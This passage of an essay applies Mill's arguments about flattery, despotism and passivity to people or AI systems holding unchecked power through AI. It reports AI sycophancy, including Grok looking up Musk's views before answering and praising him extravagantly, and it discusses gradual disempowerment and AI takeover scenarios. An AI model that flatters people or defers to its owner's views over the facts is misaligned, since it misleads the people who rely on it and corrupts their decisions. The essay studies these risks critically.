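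Developers also have commercial reasons not to enforce such rules too strictly, since people rate flattering answers highly and keep using the systems that give them. Cheng and colleagues doubt that the market will correct this, and want regulators to require tests for sycophancy before a model's release. A controller who needed no customers would not have this incentive, and could make its system as blunt as it liked. It could also train the system to reward deference, or to make people feel too important to complain. When OpenAI changed its mix of rewards in 2025, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and they could see that its manner had changed but not why. OpenAI restored the old version because it agreed with those who complained.

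## What unchecked power does to the controller

People who use flattering chatbots have little power over anyone, but husbands in Mill's time had power as well as flattery, and so would a person who controlled powerful AI. Mill claimed that all the selfishness and "self-worship" in the world came from the relation between the sexes. That is surely an exaggeration, but he also gave a fairly specific account of how men learned arrogance.

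### How boys and husbands learned arrogance

Mill wrote that a boy grew up believing he was superior to half the human race because he was male, however lazy or ignorant he might be. A foolish boy thought no woman could equal him in judgement, but the effect was worse on a boy who could see that a particular woman was wiser than he was and still believed he was entitled to command her. Schoolboys passed the idea on to one another, and before long a youth felt superior to his own mother. Mill compared him to a hereditary king, who thinks himself excellent for having "taken the trouble to be born". Mill thought unearned privilege made a few people humble and the rest proud of an advantage they had by accident.

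Mill argued that marriage then gave the young man somebody to command. This could teach forbearance to men of strong conscience and affection, but for others it was "a regularly constituted academy or gymnasium for training them in arrogance and overbearingness". Such a man restrained himself among his equals, who he knew would resist him, and took revenge on his wife for having to do so. Mill called the family a school of despotism, which taught the virtues of despots as well as their vices. He insisted that any defence of a despot at home would apply equally to a despot on a throne.

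A controller would have authority over people who could not resist, but might not have had the upbringing Mill describes. Somebody who took control at fifty would have grown up with teachers and rivals who contradicted him. Mill's observations suggest that this might only delay the damage. He noted that boys in cultivated families had to obey their mothers and could not domineer over their sisters, so they often escaped the bad influence until they reached manhood and discovered what the law allowed them. The controller's children would be exposed to that influence from the start.

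A controller might also have earned the position, or think he has, especially if he founded an AI company. Mill considered pride in accidental advantages the worst kind, so pride in real achievements might do less harm. But he also doubted that any form of domination had ever seemed unnatural to the people who held it. Aristotle thought that some peoples were slaves by nature, and American slaveowners agreed with him. A controller who believes he rules because he is unusually clever has a more respectable theory than theirs, and may be harder to persuade otherwise.

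### A few masters instead of millions

In Mill's England, nearly every man could expect to rule a wife, and children saw their fathers do it. Control through AI would give comparable power to only one person or a few. If marriage stayed equal, children would not learn arrogance from watching their parents. Power would therefore corrupt fewer people than it did under the marriage law Mill attacked, which is an advantage.

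A corrupted AI controller could do much more harm than a corrupted husband. Suppose, for illustration, that unchecked power turns one person in ten into a tyrant. Among a million husbands, 100,000 would tyrannise their wives and 900,000 would not. If one person controlled a million people, there would be a 90% chance that none of them suffered and a 10% chance that they all did. The expected number of victims is 100,000 either way, but if the single controller became a tyrant, there would be no decent masters left who could change the rules. In England, a parliament of men, most of them presumably husbands, began to give wives control of their property in 1870.

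One in ten might also be too low for the controller. The law gave power over wives to all men, including "the most brutal, and the most criminal", as Mill put it, so husbands were a fair sample of men. A controller would probably have had to compete for the position, and the winner is likely to be somebody who wanted power very much, though winning may also take self-control, which would help. A husband was also a master only at home, and outside it his equals kept his vices in check. A single controller might have no equals except foreign rulers. If a small group held control, its members could at least resist each other, provided none of them needed anything from the rest.

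Mill observed that free countries kept hereditary monarchs, who also owed their place to birth, but left the governing to ministers who had competed for their posts. This protects a country from the monarch's character only because it takes away the monarch's power.

### Why subordinates report what the boss already believes

Even a modest controller needs accurate information, and the people who supply it may have reasons to distort it. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, explained how this can happen when the boss has no vanity and wants to hear the truth.

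A boss wants a worker to investigate something, but cannot see how hard he works or easily verify what he finds. So she judges him by how well his findings match what she has learned herself. This encourages him to work, since two careful people who study the same facts should reach similar answers. But it also encourages him to find out what she thinks and report that.

In an invented example, a ruler has private information that leads him to expect a harvest of 100. An official surveys the fields and estimates 60. Their information is equally good, so the best estimate is the average, 80. The ruler pays the official more the closer his report is to the ruler's own figure, then averages the report with that figure.

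| What the official knows about the ruler's view | What he reports | What the ruler concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 80 |
| A rumour that he expects 100, as good a guide to his view as the survey | 80 | 90 |
| The exact figure | 100 | 100 |

An official who doesn't know the ruler's view can do no better than report what his survey found, but one who knows the exact figure the ruler believes has no reason to do a survey. The ruler then ends up more confident and more wrong, because he thinks two sources agree. A shrewd ruler will suspect that reports lean towards his opinion, but he can't correct for this without knowing what each official had heard about it.

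Prendergast showed that a firm may do better without incentive pay, because workers then have more reason to be honest, even though they have less reason to work hard. The urge to conform also tends to make firms centralise decisions more than they otherwise would. In a dictatorship, that would leave even more to the judgement of the ruler everyone is agreeing with.

The theory does not require pride, so it could apply to an AI controller that did not care about praise. If the system scored people's reports by comparing them with its own estimates, people would try to guess those estimates. The system would lose information as a result, even though people would not think of this as flattery and the system would not enjoy it.

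Later economists found ways around the problem. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, showed that a well-designed contract can get both effort and honesty from the worker. Häfner and Taylor (2022), in *On young Turks and yes men*, studied advisers who misstate the size of their results. When a project is expensive, advisers overstate their results, so the boss should commit to ignoring extreme recommendations. When a project is cheap, advisers understate their results, so the boss should commit to ignoring mild recommendations. These solutions work if the boss keeps to terms set in advance. A court can enforce the terms of an employment contract, but nobody could enforce them against an unchecked controller.

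Competition may also limit the damage. Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, argued that companies full of yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, and that the serious problem is in government, where there is no market to correct the mistake. He may overestimate markets, but a controller without competitors would face even less correction than an ordinary government.

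The simplest remedy is for the boss to keep quiet. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, points out that in such a model, bosses should hide their opinions until the last moment and discourage subordinates from comparing notes. Real bosses usually do the reverse. The post suggests that they may want to display their dominance, or that their own bosses may judge them in the same way. An unchecked controller answers to nobody, so only the first motive would apply. Rulers who make speeches would also find it hard to keep their opinions secret.

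### Flattered chief executives

Flattery can also change what powerful people think of themselves. *Set up for a Fall* (Park, Westphal and Stern, 2011) studied this among chief executives of large American companies. In January 2001 the researchers sent questionnaires to the chief executives of 1,350 listed firms, then surveyed the directors and senior managers who dealt with those who replied. The final sample had 451 chief executives and 3,135 of these colleagues, and the researchers followed the chief executives until 2007.

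Among other things, colleagues reported an average of 3.64 occasions in the past year when they had complimented the chief executive in a way that slightly exaggerated his or her insight, and 3.31 when they had agreed with the executive's view on strategy without fully sharing it. The researchers measured overconfidence by comparing executives' ratings of their own judgement and leadership with their colleagues' ratings of them.

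Executives who received more flattery were more overconfident, and overconfident executives were less likely to change strategy when their firms did badly. Firms that did not change strategy tended to keep doing badly, which made boards more likely to dismiss the executive. At firms with poor results, a one-standard-deviation increase in flattery raised the likelihood of dismissal by 64 per cent.

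Park et al. also asked how often executives' colleagues had passed on negative information, such as news about results or competitors. Flattered executives heard as much of it as anyone, but they seem to have explained it away. One manager described praising a chief executive for leading his company through a rough patch, without mentioning that conditions had been improving across the industry.

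The researchers could not assign flattery at random, and conceited people may attract it. The results held when they controlled for a measure of narcissism and, for the 313 executives where this was possible, for earlier overconfidence. All the companies were American, and some other cultures may be less prone to this kind of overconfidence.

Most of the potential flatterers in the study were directors and managers at other companies, who might want a recommendation for a seat on a board, rather than the executive's subordinates. So people of similar rank do not always keep each other modest, and a small ruling group may not correct its own members. Praise in the press had no separate effect once the researchers took colleagues' flattery into account, perhaps because executives respect other executives more than they respect journalists.

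The boards in this study could dismiss a chief executive misled by flattery. A wife had no such power over her husband, and a population would have none over an unchecked controller, so the controller's error could last for the controller's lifetime.

Flatterers may also come to dislike the person they flatter. INSEAD Knowledge describes research by Gareth Keeves, James Westphal and Michael McDonald, who found that managers who ingratiate themselves with their chief executive quickly grow resentful. The article links this resentment to the fall of Al Dunlap, an American executive known for intimidating his managers, who were quick to help the people investigating him. A controller who knew about such research might well prefer advice from AI.

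### Grok's praise of Elon Musk

An AI adviser has no career to protect, so it might seem to have no reason to flatter anyone. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is the best-known test of this with a powerful owner. In January 2025 Grok showed considerable independence. Users asked whether Musk was a good person, and it answered that he was not, giving reasons that included the spread of misinformation and labour practices at his companies, according to Morris (2025), in *Is Elon Musk a good person?*

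Musk once complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media". In July, Fortune (2025) reported that users had noticed the chatbot's answers shifting to the right, and quoted a programmer who attributed the shift to a change xAI had just made to Grok's standing instructions.

A new version, Grok 4, came out the same week. The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions* reports that when a user asked it about the conflict in the Middle East, it looked up Musk's posts on the subject. The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025) says it often did this on sensitive subjects, although its official instructions did not tell it to. xAI explained that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, but knew that xAI had made it, and so searched for what the company or Musk had said (quoted in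 Willison, 2025). Grok acted much like the official who finds out the ruler's estimate before writing his report, although it was not paid to agree.

Around 20 November 2025, Grok began to praise Musk extravagantly in public replies on X, his social network. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reports that Grok called Musk fitter than LeBron James, smarter than Einstein and the greatest person in modern history, and said he would beat Mike Tyson in a fight. Users competed to find a contest that Grok would pick Musk to lose, and at first they struggled. Many of the posts then disappeared. Moore reported for the British radio station LBC that by Friday Grok had stopped answering questions that compared Musk with other people.

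Musk wrote that "adversarial prompting" had manipulated Grok into saying absurdly positive things about him. xAI gave no fuller explanation, and answered Engadget's questions with "Legacy Media Lies". Some users were trying to provoke Grok, but asking who is the greatest person in modern history is not adversarial. Engadget noted that the praise began within days of the Grok 4.1 update. *Grok's Elon Musk worship is getting weird*, a Verge article, adds that Grok's instructions had changed three days earlier and that the private version of the chatbot did not praise Musk in the same way. This suggests that the cause was the public version's instructions or set-up rather than the underlying model, but nobody outside xAI can be sure.

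There is no evidence that Musk asked for the praise or believed it. But the episode shows that a powerful man can receive lavish flattery from a machine that has nothing to gain from him. If AI replaces the officials and courtiers around a ruler, he could still be flattered.

Crude praise is fairly harmless because everyone laughs at it. Park and colleagues found that flattery did more to keep executives attached to a failing strategy when it was sophisticated, such as a request for advice. An AI adviser that privately told a ruler his plan was sound, with a few minor reservations, would be much harder to catch. Remembering that a machine was talking might not help the ruler either, since knowing this did not protect the participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

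### The honest adviser

AI could also give a ruler more honest advice than any court has. Courtiers shade the truth to protect their positions and families, which an AI adviser doesn't have. It could read every report from the provinces instead of relying on a minister's summary, and it could tell the ruler in private that he was wrong, letting him change his mind without losing face.

AI also makes it easier to hide the ruler's opinion. Officials know what the ruler has said in public, but he can question a copy of an AI system that has not been told who is asking or what answer he hopes for. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests suggest that withholding such information would help, since every model wrongly agreed more often when it was given the user's profile. A ruler could also consult a hundred copies separately, whereas ministers talk to each other, although copies of one model would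 tend to make the same mistakes.

Hiding the question's source does not always work. A system that can search the internet can look up the ruler's views, as Grok 4 did, and one trained on the country's newspapers has probably learned them already. The adviser also depends on its data, so if frightened officials still write the reports, even an honest summary will repeat what they made up.

An adviser would have to learn from something other than the ruler's approval, since training on approval is a known source of sycophancy. Where the facts eventually come out, its developers can score its forecasts against them. A common rule for weather forecasts squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome and uses the result as the penalty, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the adviser forecasts a 70 per cent chance that a new tax will cause riots, the penalty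 is 0.09 if it does and 0.49 if it does not.

- If it reports 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.
- If it reports a more welcome 0.3, the expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.7² + 0.3 × 0.3² = 0.37.

The honest report has the lowest expected penalty, whatever the ruler's opinion. This removes the difficulty in Prendergast's theory, where the boss had nothing better than her own view to compare the report with. But the facts will never settle some of the questions on which a ruler most needs honest advice, such as whether a law is unjust or whether he should step down. Even the tax forecast goes untested if he takes the advice and drops the tax.

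The ruler would also have to listen to honest advice. The flattered executives heard plenty of bad news and carried on regardless, so one honest adviser among many flatterers might achieve little. The ruler might also prefer the flatterers' company, as more than half the participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study did.

The hardest problem is that the controller can change the adviser. A king could execute an honest minister, but he could not edit his opinions, and the next minister might share them. The controller of an AI adviser can alter every copy at once, even without meaning any harm. If he marks the answers he finds helpful and his engineers train the system on those marks, it will drift towards agreeing with him, and he will think it is improving.

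In July 2025, xAI instructed Grok to answer from its own independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI (The Decoder, 2025), which is the kind of rule an honest adviser needs. The company also said it was working on a fix to the model itself. Four months later, Grok was telling people that Musk was the greatest person in modern history. Either the instruction was still in force and had not worked, or xAI had been free to drop it.

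A ruler who wanted honest advice could keep an old copy of the adviser that nobody was allowed to retrain, and investigate whenever the old and new versions disagreed. This safeguard would last only as long as he chose to keep the old copy. A firmer solution is to give control of the training to somebody he cannot overrule, such as a court or an independent auditor. But then his power would no longer be entirely unchecked, and whoever trained the adviser would have a good deal of influence over him. Rulers who already listen to criticism are probably the most willing to accept this.

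An AI controller would have no courtiers to mislead it, and there is no evidence that deference makes an AI system arrogant in the way Mill described. It would still need to find out whether its decisions were working. If it kept learning from ratings given by the people under its control, those who feared it would rate its decisions highly, and it would learn to carry on as before.

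## Passivity under a ruler whom no one needs to please

If a controller ignored praise and already knew whatever it needed to know, people would have no reason to flatter it or slant their reports. By the character argument alone, they should come to little harm. But Mill also argued, in *Considerations on Representative Government*, published eight years before his book on marriage, that even a good ruler with absolute power makes a whole people passive. This can happen to any number of subjects, even if the ruler doesn't love them, watch them or enjoy their compliments.

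### The case against a good despot

Mill rejected the common saying that despotic monarchy would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed. For the sake of argument, he assumed that this despot would provide good laws, honest judges and light taxes, and would even have the all-seeing knowledge the job required. "One man of superhuman mental activity" would then manage everything for a people who had no say in it, and Mill asked what sort of human beings such rule would produce.

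Mill expected the subjects of such a ruler to stop thinking about almost anything beyond their own homes. Thinking is hard work, and he held that all but a few people in each generation do it only when they expect to use the result. Subjects who cannot affect a decision have little reason to learn about it. Some might learn a little about public affairs, but only in the way people know about a craft when they have "never handled a tool".

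Their feelings would shrink too. "The food of feeling is action," Mill wrote, and a person with nothing to do for his country will not care for it. He thought even family affection depends on what relatives choose to do for each other. People who leave everything to the government stop caring how it is run and put up with its failures as they would with a storm. Rousseau had hoped for something very like this acceptance, because people who see decisions this way do not plead or scheme, but Mill took it as a sign that they had stopped caring.

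Mill thought that in a civilised country a good despotism does more harm than a bad one, because it makes people more passive. He argued that the mild rule of the emperor Augustus left the Romans without the spirit to rebel against Tiberius, but the emperors' soldiers and money explain the lack of rebellion at least as well. His other evidence, a sweeping contrast of Greece and Rome with the supposedly stagnant peoples of Asia, reflects the prejudices of his time more than history.

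The French writer and politician Alexis de Tocqueville had described a similar danger in the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), which Mill reviewed. Tocqueville imagined a crowd of equal citizens, each absorbed in family and small pleasures. An immense, mild power stands over them, secures their comforts, foresees their needs and directs their work. Unlike a parent, who prepares children for adulthood, it keeps its citizens in permanent childhood. It seldom forces anyone to act but constantly hinders people from acting, until the nation is a flock of "timid and industrious animals" with the government as its shepherd.

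Tocqueville's citizens could still vote, but he doubted that voting would help, because people who had given up managing their own small affairs would be bad at choosing who should manage the large ones. Mill's subjects lose their energy because a despot shuts them out of great decisions, whereas Tocqueville's lose it by giving up many minor ones. On Tocqueville's account, people could become passive even without an unchecked controller.

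### Apathy instead of cunning

The two arguments predict different vices, and different evidence would support them.

| | Character argument | Passivity argument |
|---|---|---|
| What the ruler must be like | Able to notice people, and open to influence | In charge of everything that matters |
| What people do | Study the ruler and try to please | Turn to private life and leave the rest alone |
| Predicted vices | Cunning, servility, concealment | Apathy, ignorance of public matters, narrow sympathies |
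| Evidence in favour | People who have learned to flatter go on flattering where it gains them nothing | People without a say know and care less, and remain so for a while after they get one |
| Evidence against | People drop the act as soon as it is safe | People without a say stay informed and active |

Cunning and passivity exclude each other to some extent, because cunning takes effort. A wife who studies her husband's moods all day is not mentally passive. But the same person could be cunning about her flat and indifferent to her country, since she has some hope of influencing what happens to her flat and no hope of influencing the country.

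Silence is harder to interpret. The mothers Soss interviewed had learned that speaking up at the welfare office was risky, which would make them cautious, and futile, which would make them apathetic. An observer couldn't tell caution from apathy until the risk was gone. Cautious people should then speak up, while apathetic people should find that they have little to say.

By that test, the revolutions of 1989 count against Mill as well as Wollstonecraft, because people with hardly any say in government were able to organise. But the governments of Eastern Europe were far from a good despotism. Shops were often short of goods, so ordinary families had to do a lot for themselves, by queuing, bartering, repairing and improvising.

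### When AI does the ordinary business of life

Mill conceded that even under a despot the "common business of life" would keep some intelligence and practical ability alive, though within a narrow range of ideas, because each family has to do that business for itself. In 1861 this business included keeping accounts, bargaining with tradesmen, nursing the sick and finding work for the children.

AI systems can now take over much of the planning, paperwork and negotiating, and better robots could take over much of the rest. If a controller supplied such systems to everyone, people would lose the practice in using their abilities that Mill thought even a despot had to leave them. Researchers have begun to study whether those abilities would then decline, which is partly an empirical question.

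*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. Some participants worked through problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, which would give them the correct answer if they asked. The researchers then removed it without warning and set three more problems. Other participants worked alone throughout. Anyone could skip a problem, and since nobody's pay depended on right answers, the researchers took skipping as a sign of giving up.

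| Last three problems | Solved after losing AI | Solved by people who never had AI | Skipped after losing AI | Skipped by people who never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues dropped people who could not solve at least three of the early problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying, so more of them stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, they screened people with a test beforehand. The gap in solving shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the gap in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

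How people used the AI seems to have mattered. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of those with the AI said they mainly asked it for answers. They later solved 65 per cent of the problems and skipped 13 per cent. Those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent and skipped 5 per cent, much like people who had worked alone. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the people in each group, although the groups had done about equally well beforehand.

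These sessions lasted about fifteen minutes, and the test came immediately afterwards. Some participants may just have been annoyed at losing their helper. The results also fit Mill's argument a little awkwardly, because people who worked alone skipped few problems even though nothing depended on their answers. A taste for thinking without any outward effect is apparently not so unusual, at least for fifteen minutes when people are asked to do it.

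Studies of students cover longer periods. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which roughly 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Students with GPT-4 did 48 per cent better in practice but 17 per cent worse in a later exam without it. A version that did not simply give answers largely avoided this harm, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026). The same paper cites a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues on 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. Students who took up AI got higher marks for homework and lower marks in closed-book exams, but they had chosen for themselves to use it. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), researchers randomly gave some students earlier access to AI. These students also did better on homework, but their exam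 results did not differ detectably from those of other students.

Other randomised experiments found no harm or even a benefit. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) had 1,174 Argentine adults work out what had gone wrong in an imaginary business. Those with an AI assistant wrote much better answers. When later asked to explain the problem and recall the details without it, they did no worse than people who had never had it, and the less educated did slightly better. Among those who had used the AI heavily, only people who had also kept working hard themselves did substantially better in this second part.

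In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject and write an essay on it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test immediately afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later, with no AI allowed in either test. The gains faded for the 9 per cent of AI users who had mostly used it to write the essay for them.

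People tended to lose ability, or fail to gain it, when AI did the work for them, and to keep or improve it when they went on working alongside the AI, so the results conflict less than they first appear to. Mill would have expected this, since he thought people keep the faculties they use. The results also mean that a controller could prevent much of the decline by supplying AI that teaches and gives hints.

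A person or small group in control of an AI might not want to educate people. Mill observed that real education makes people want to run their own lives, whatever the educator intended. For example, the philosophers who challenged authority in eighteenth-century France had been pupils of the Jesuits. A ruler who wanted a quiet population would do better to give people answers, and most of them would probably be grateful.

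### Doctors who worked without their AI

The best-known study of skilled professionals concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to point out suspicious spots. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined without it in the three months afterwards. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

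The study compared two periods, and something besides AI may have changed between them. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but the average number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which can make a large difference.

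Pedersen, Mori and colleagues found no such loss in a Norwegian trial published in June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of patients before the period with AI, 26.7 per cent during it and 27.2 per cent after it. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, but most of that improvement disappeared afterwards once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. This trial wasn't randomised either, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Together, the two studies leave open whether AI makes doctors worse.

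Older technologies give some reason for optimism. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, cite reviews of dozens of classroom studies in which calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. But calculators left people to decide what to calculate, whereas AI can make that decision too. The paper also cites research closer to Mill's worry, in which automation left airline pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next.

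None of this research measured whether people cared less about their country or their neighbours, which was at least half of Mill's prediction. Poor performance on fractions is not apathy, and giving up sooner is only somewhat closer to it.

### Gradual disempowerment

Mill blamed passivity on a despot. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could end up in much the same position without a despot and without anyone planning it. In their account, economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who might refuse orders. As AI gets better than people at these jobs, each firm and government has a reason to replace them, and those that hold back lose out to competitors.

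Each loss also makes the others worse. If people lose their wages and depend on payments from the state, the state gains power over them just as it stops needing their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil revenue, where citizens who pay little tax tend to take less part in politics. At the extreme, they write, people would live like cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. They would resemble Tocqueville's flock, except that he described its animals as industrious.

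They also describe how abilities could decline before AI has taken over anything, because people stop investing in skills that they expect machines to acquire. Suppose that learning bookkeeping takes effort valued at 100 and brings benefits worth 10 a year. Over a thirty-year career the benefits total 300, so the skill is well worth learning. If software will do the job in five years, they total only 50, which is less than the effort required. In Mill's account, subjects stop thinking because a despot would ignore their conclusions. A young bookkeeper might stop learning for a similar reason, even if nobody has forbidden her to learn.

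*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes posted online, offers a serious reply. It argues that if AI systems do what their owners want, income that used to go to workers will go to the human owners of capital. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading and agree to stop. It concludes that the likely outcome is extreme power for a few people rather than the disempowerment of everyone. It adds that handing decisions to well-behaved AI might be an excellent idea, since humans are often selfish and incompetent.

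That may well be right about who ends up in control, but it changes little for everyone else, because a population managed by a few dozen people has no more to do than one managed by machines. Better decisions would not answer Mill's objection either, since he already granted that the despot would decide well.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, has a different objection to gradual scenarios like this one, in which society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition and every feedback makes matters worse. Jedlička thinks real people would interpret what was happening, organise and fight, as they have over earlier technologies, and that the conflict could come well before the most powerful AI does. The users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o are a small example. But resistance takes people who are used to acting together, so Jedlička's forecast depends partly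 on Mill being wrong, or at least on people noticing before they lose their spirit, which Mill thought took the Romans nearly two generations.

### Whether private life is enough

People who had lost any say in public affairs might still live well. Mill expected them to turn to material interests and then to the "amusement and ornamentation" of private life. He took this as a sign that a nation had begun to decline, though many readers will think such a life sounds pleasant.

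*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes disenfranchisement, in which humans lose their influence over the shape of civilisation, from incapacitation, in which they lose the capacity to build flourishing lives of their own. Mill in effect claimed that disenfranchisement brings on a good deal of incapacitation, but he asserted this more than he showed it. Yet people still study chess for years with no prospect of advancing the game, although computers have beaten the best human players since the 1990s. Kulveit and colleagues also mention Indigenous cultures in North America, which have little influence over the states they live in but in some ways produce more art, and reach more people, than ever.

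Mill's remark about affection is harder to answer. If family love depends on the things people do for each other, an AI that cooks, nurses a sick parent and listens patiently at any hour may remove some of what sustains it. Chess survives because players want human opponents. Private life would likewise need to keep other things that people want from each other rather than from a machine, but participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study had already begun to find a flattering chatbot nearly as understanding as their friends.

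### Power held in reserve

A controller could also leave people to govern themselves and step in only in an emergency. Mill considered a despot who held his power "in reserve" in this way while councils, newspapers and local bodies continued their work. He admitted that this arrangement would remove a considerable part of the harm, because people could again become capable of managing public affairs.

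Mill doubted that the arrangement would last. Even while it did, he wrote, citizens could never forget that they held their liberty on sufferance. They would be "legally slaves, though of a prudent, or indulgent, master". He later made the same complaint about wives with kind husbands. The complaint is about unfreedom and does not show that anyone would become passive. By Mill's own admission, then, the passivity argument largely fails if the controller holds its power in reserve and leaves people decisions that matter.

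Local councils in England face a milder form of this dependence. The British Parliament can abolish any of them, but councillors elsewhere did not lose interest in schools and parking when it abolished the Greater London Council in 1986. Parliament, however, answers to voters and knows little about most councils. People might take less care if they believed that a superintelligent AI was watching and would correct any serious mistake, much as a learner driver may brake late with an instructor in the next seat. To keep them careful, the controller would have to let them make some bad mistakes, which a kind controller might find difficult.

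### Ease, exclusion and dependence

Under Mill's good despotism, subjects depend on the ruler's will, have no say, and leave the work of governing to someone else. Any of these three conditions might cause the passivity, and in a few cases some are present without the others.

Exclusion on its own often makes people active. In the 1840s most British working men did not have the right to vote, and the Chartist movement collected millions of signatures demanding it. Mill presented a petition for women's suffrage to Parliament in 1866. He could reply that the petitioners had newspapers, public meetings and some hope of success, and that people under a real despotism would have none of these. If so, hopelessness causes more of the passivity than exclusion does.

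Dependence on its own doesn't seem to make people idle either. Smith's Highland tenants lived at their landowner's mercy and still had to farm. Of the possible causes of passivity, ease has the best evidence, although that evidence comes from short experiments. Some of Liu's participants gave up sooner even though nobody ruled them or shut them out of anything.

An unchecked controller with powerful AI could impose all three conditions at once, and the population living under them would be the hardest test of Mill's prediction. But if ease is the main cause of passivity, a constitution that put the controller firmly under the law would not prevent it. Free citizens who owned their AI systems and depended on nobody could still become as passive as the flock Tocqueville described. People under an unchecked ruler might stay mentally active if they were left difficult work to do.
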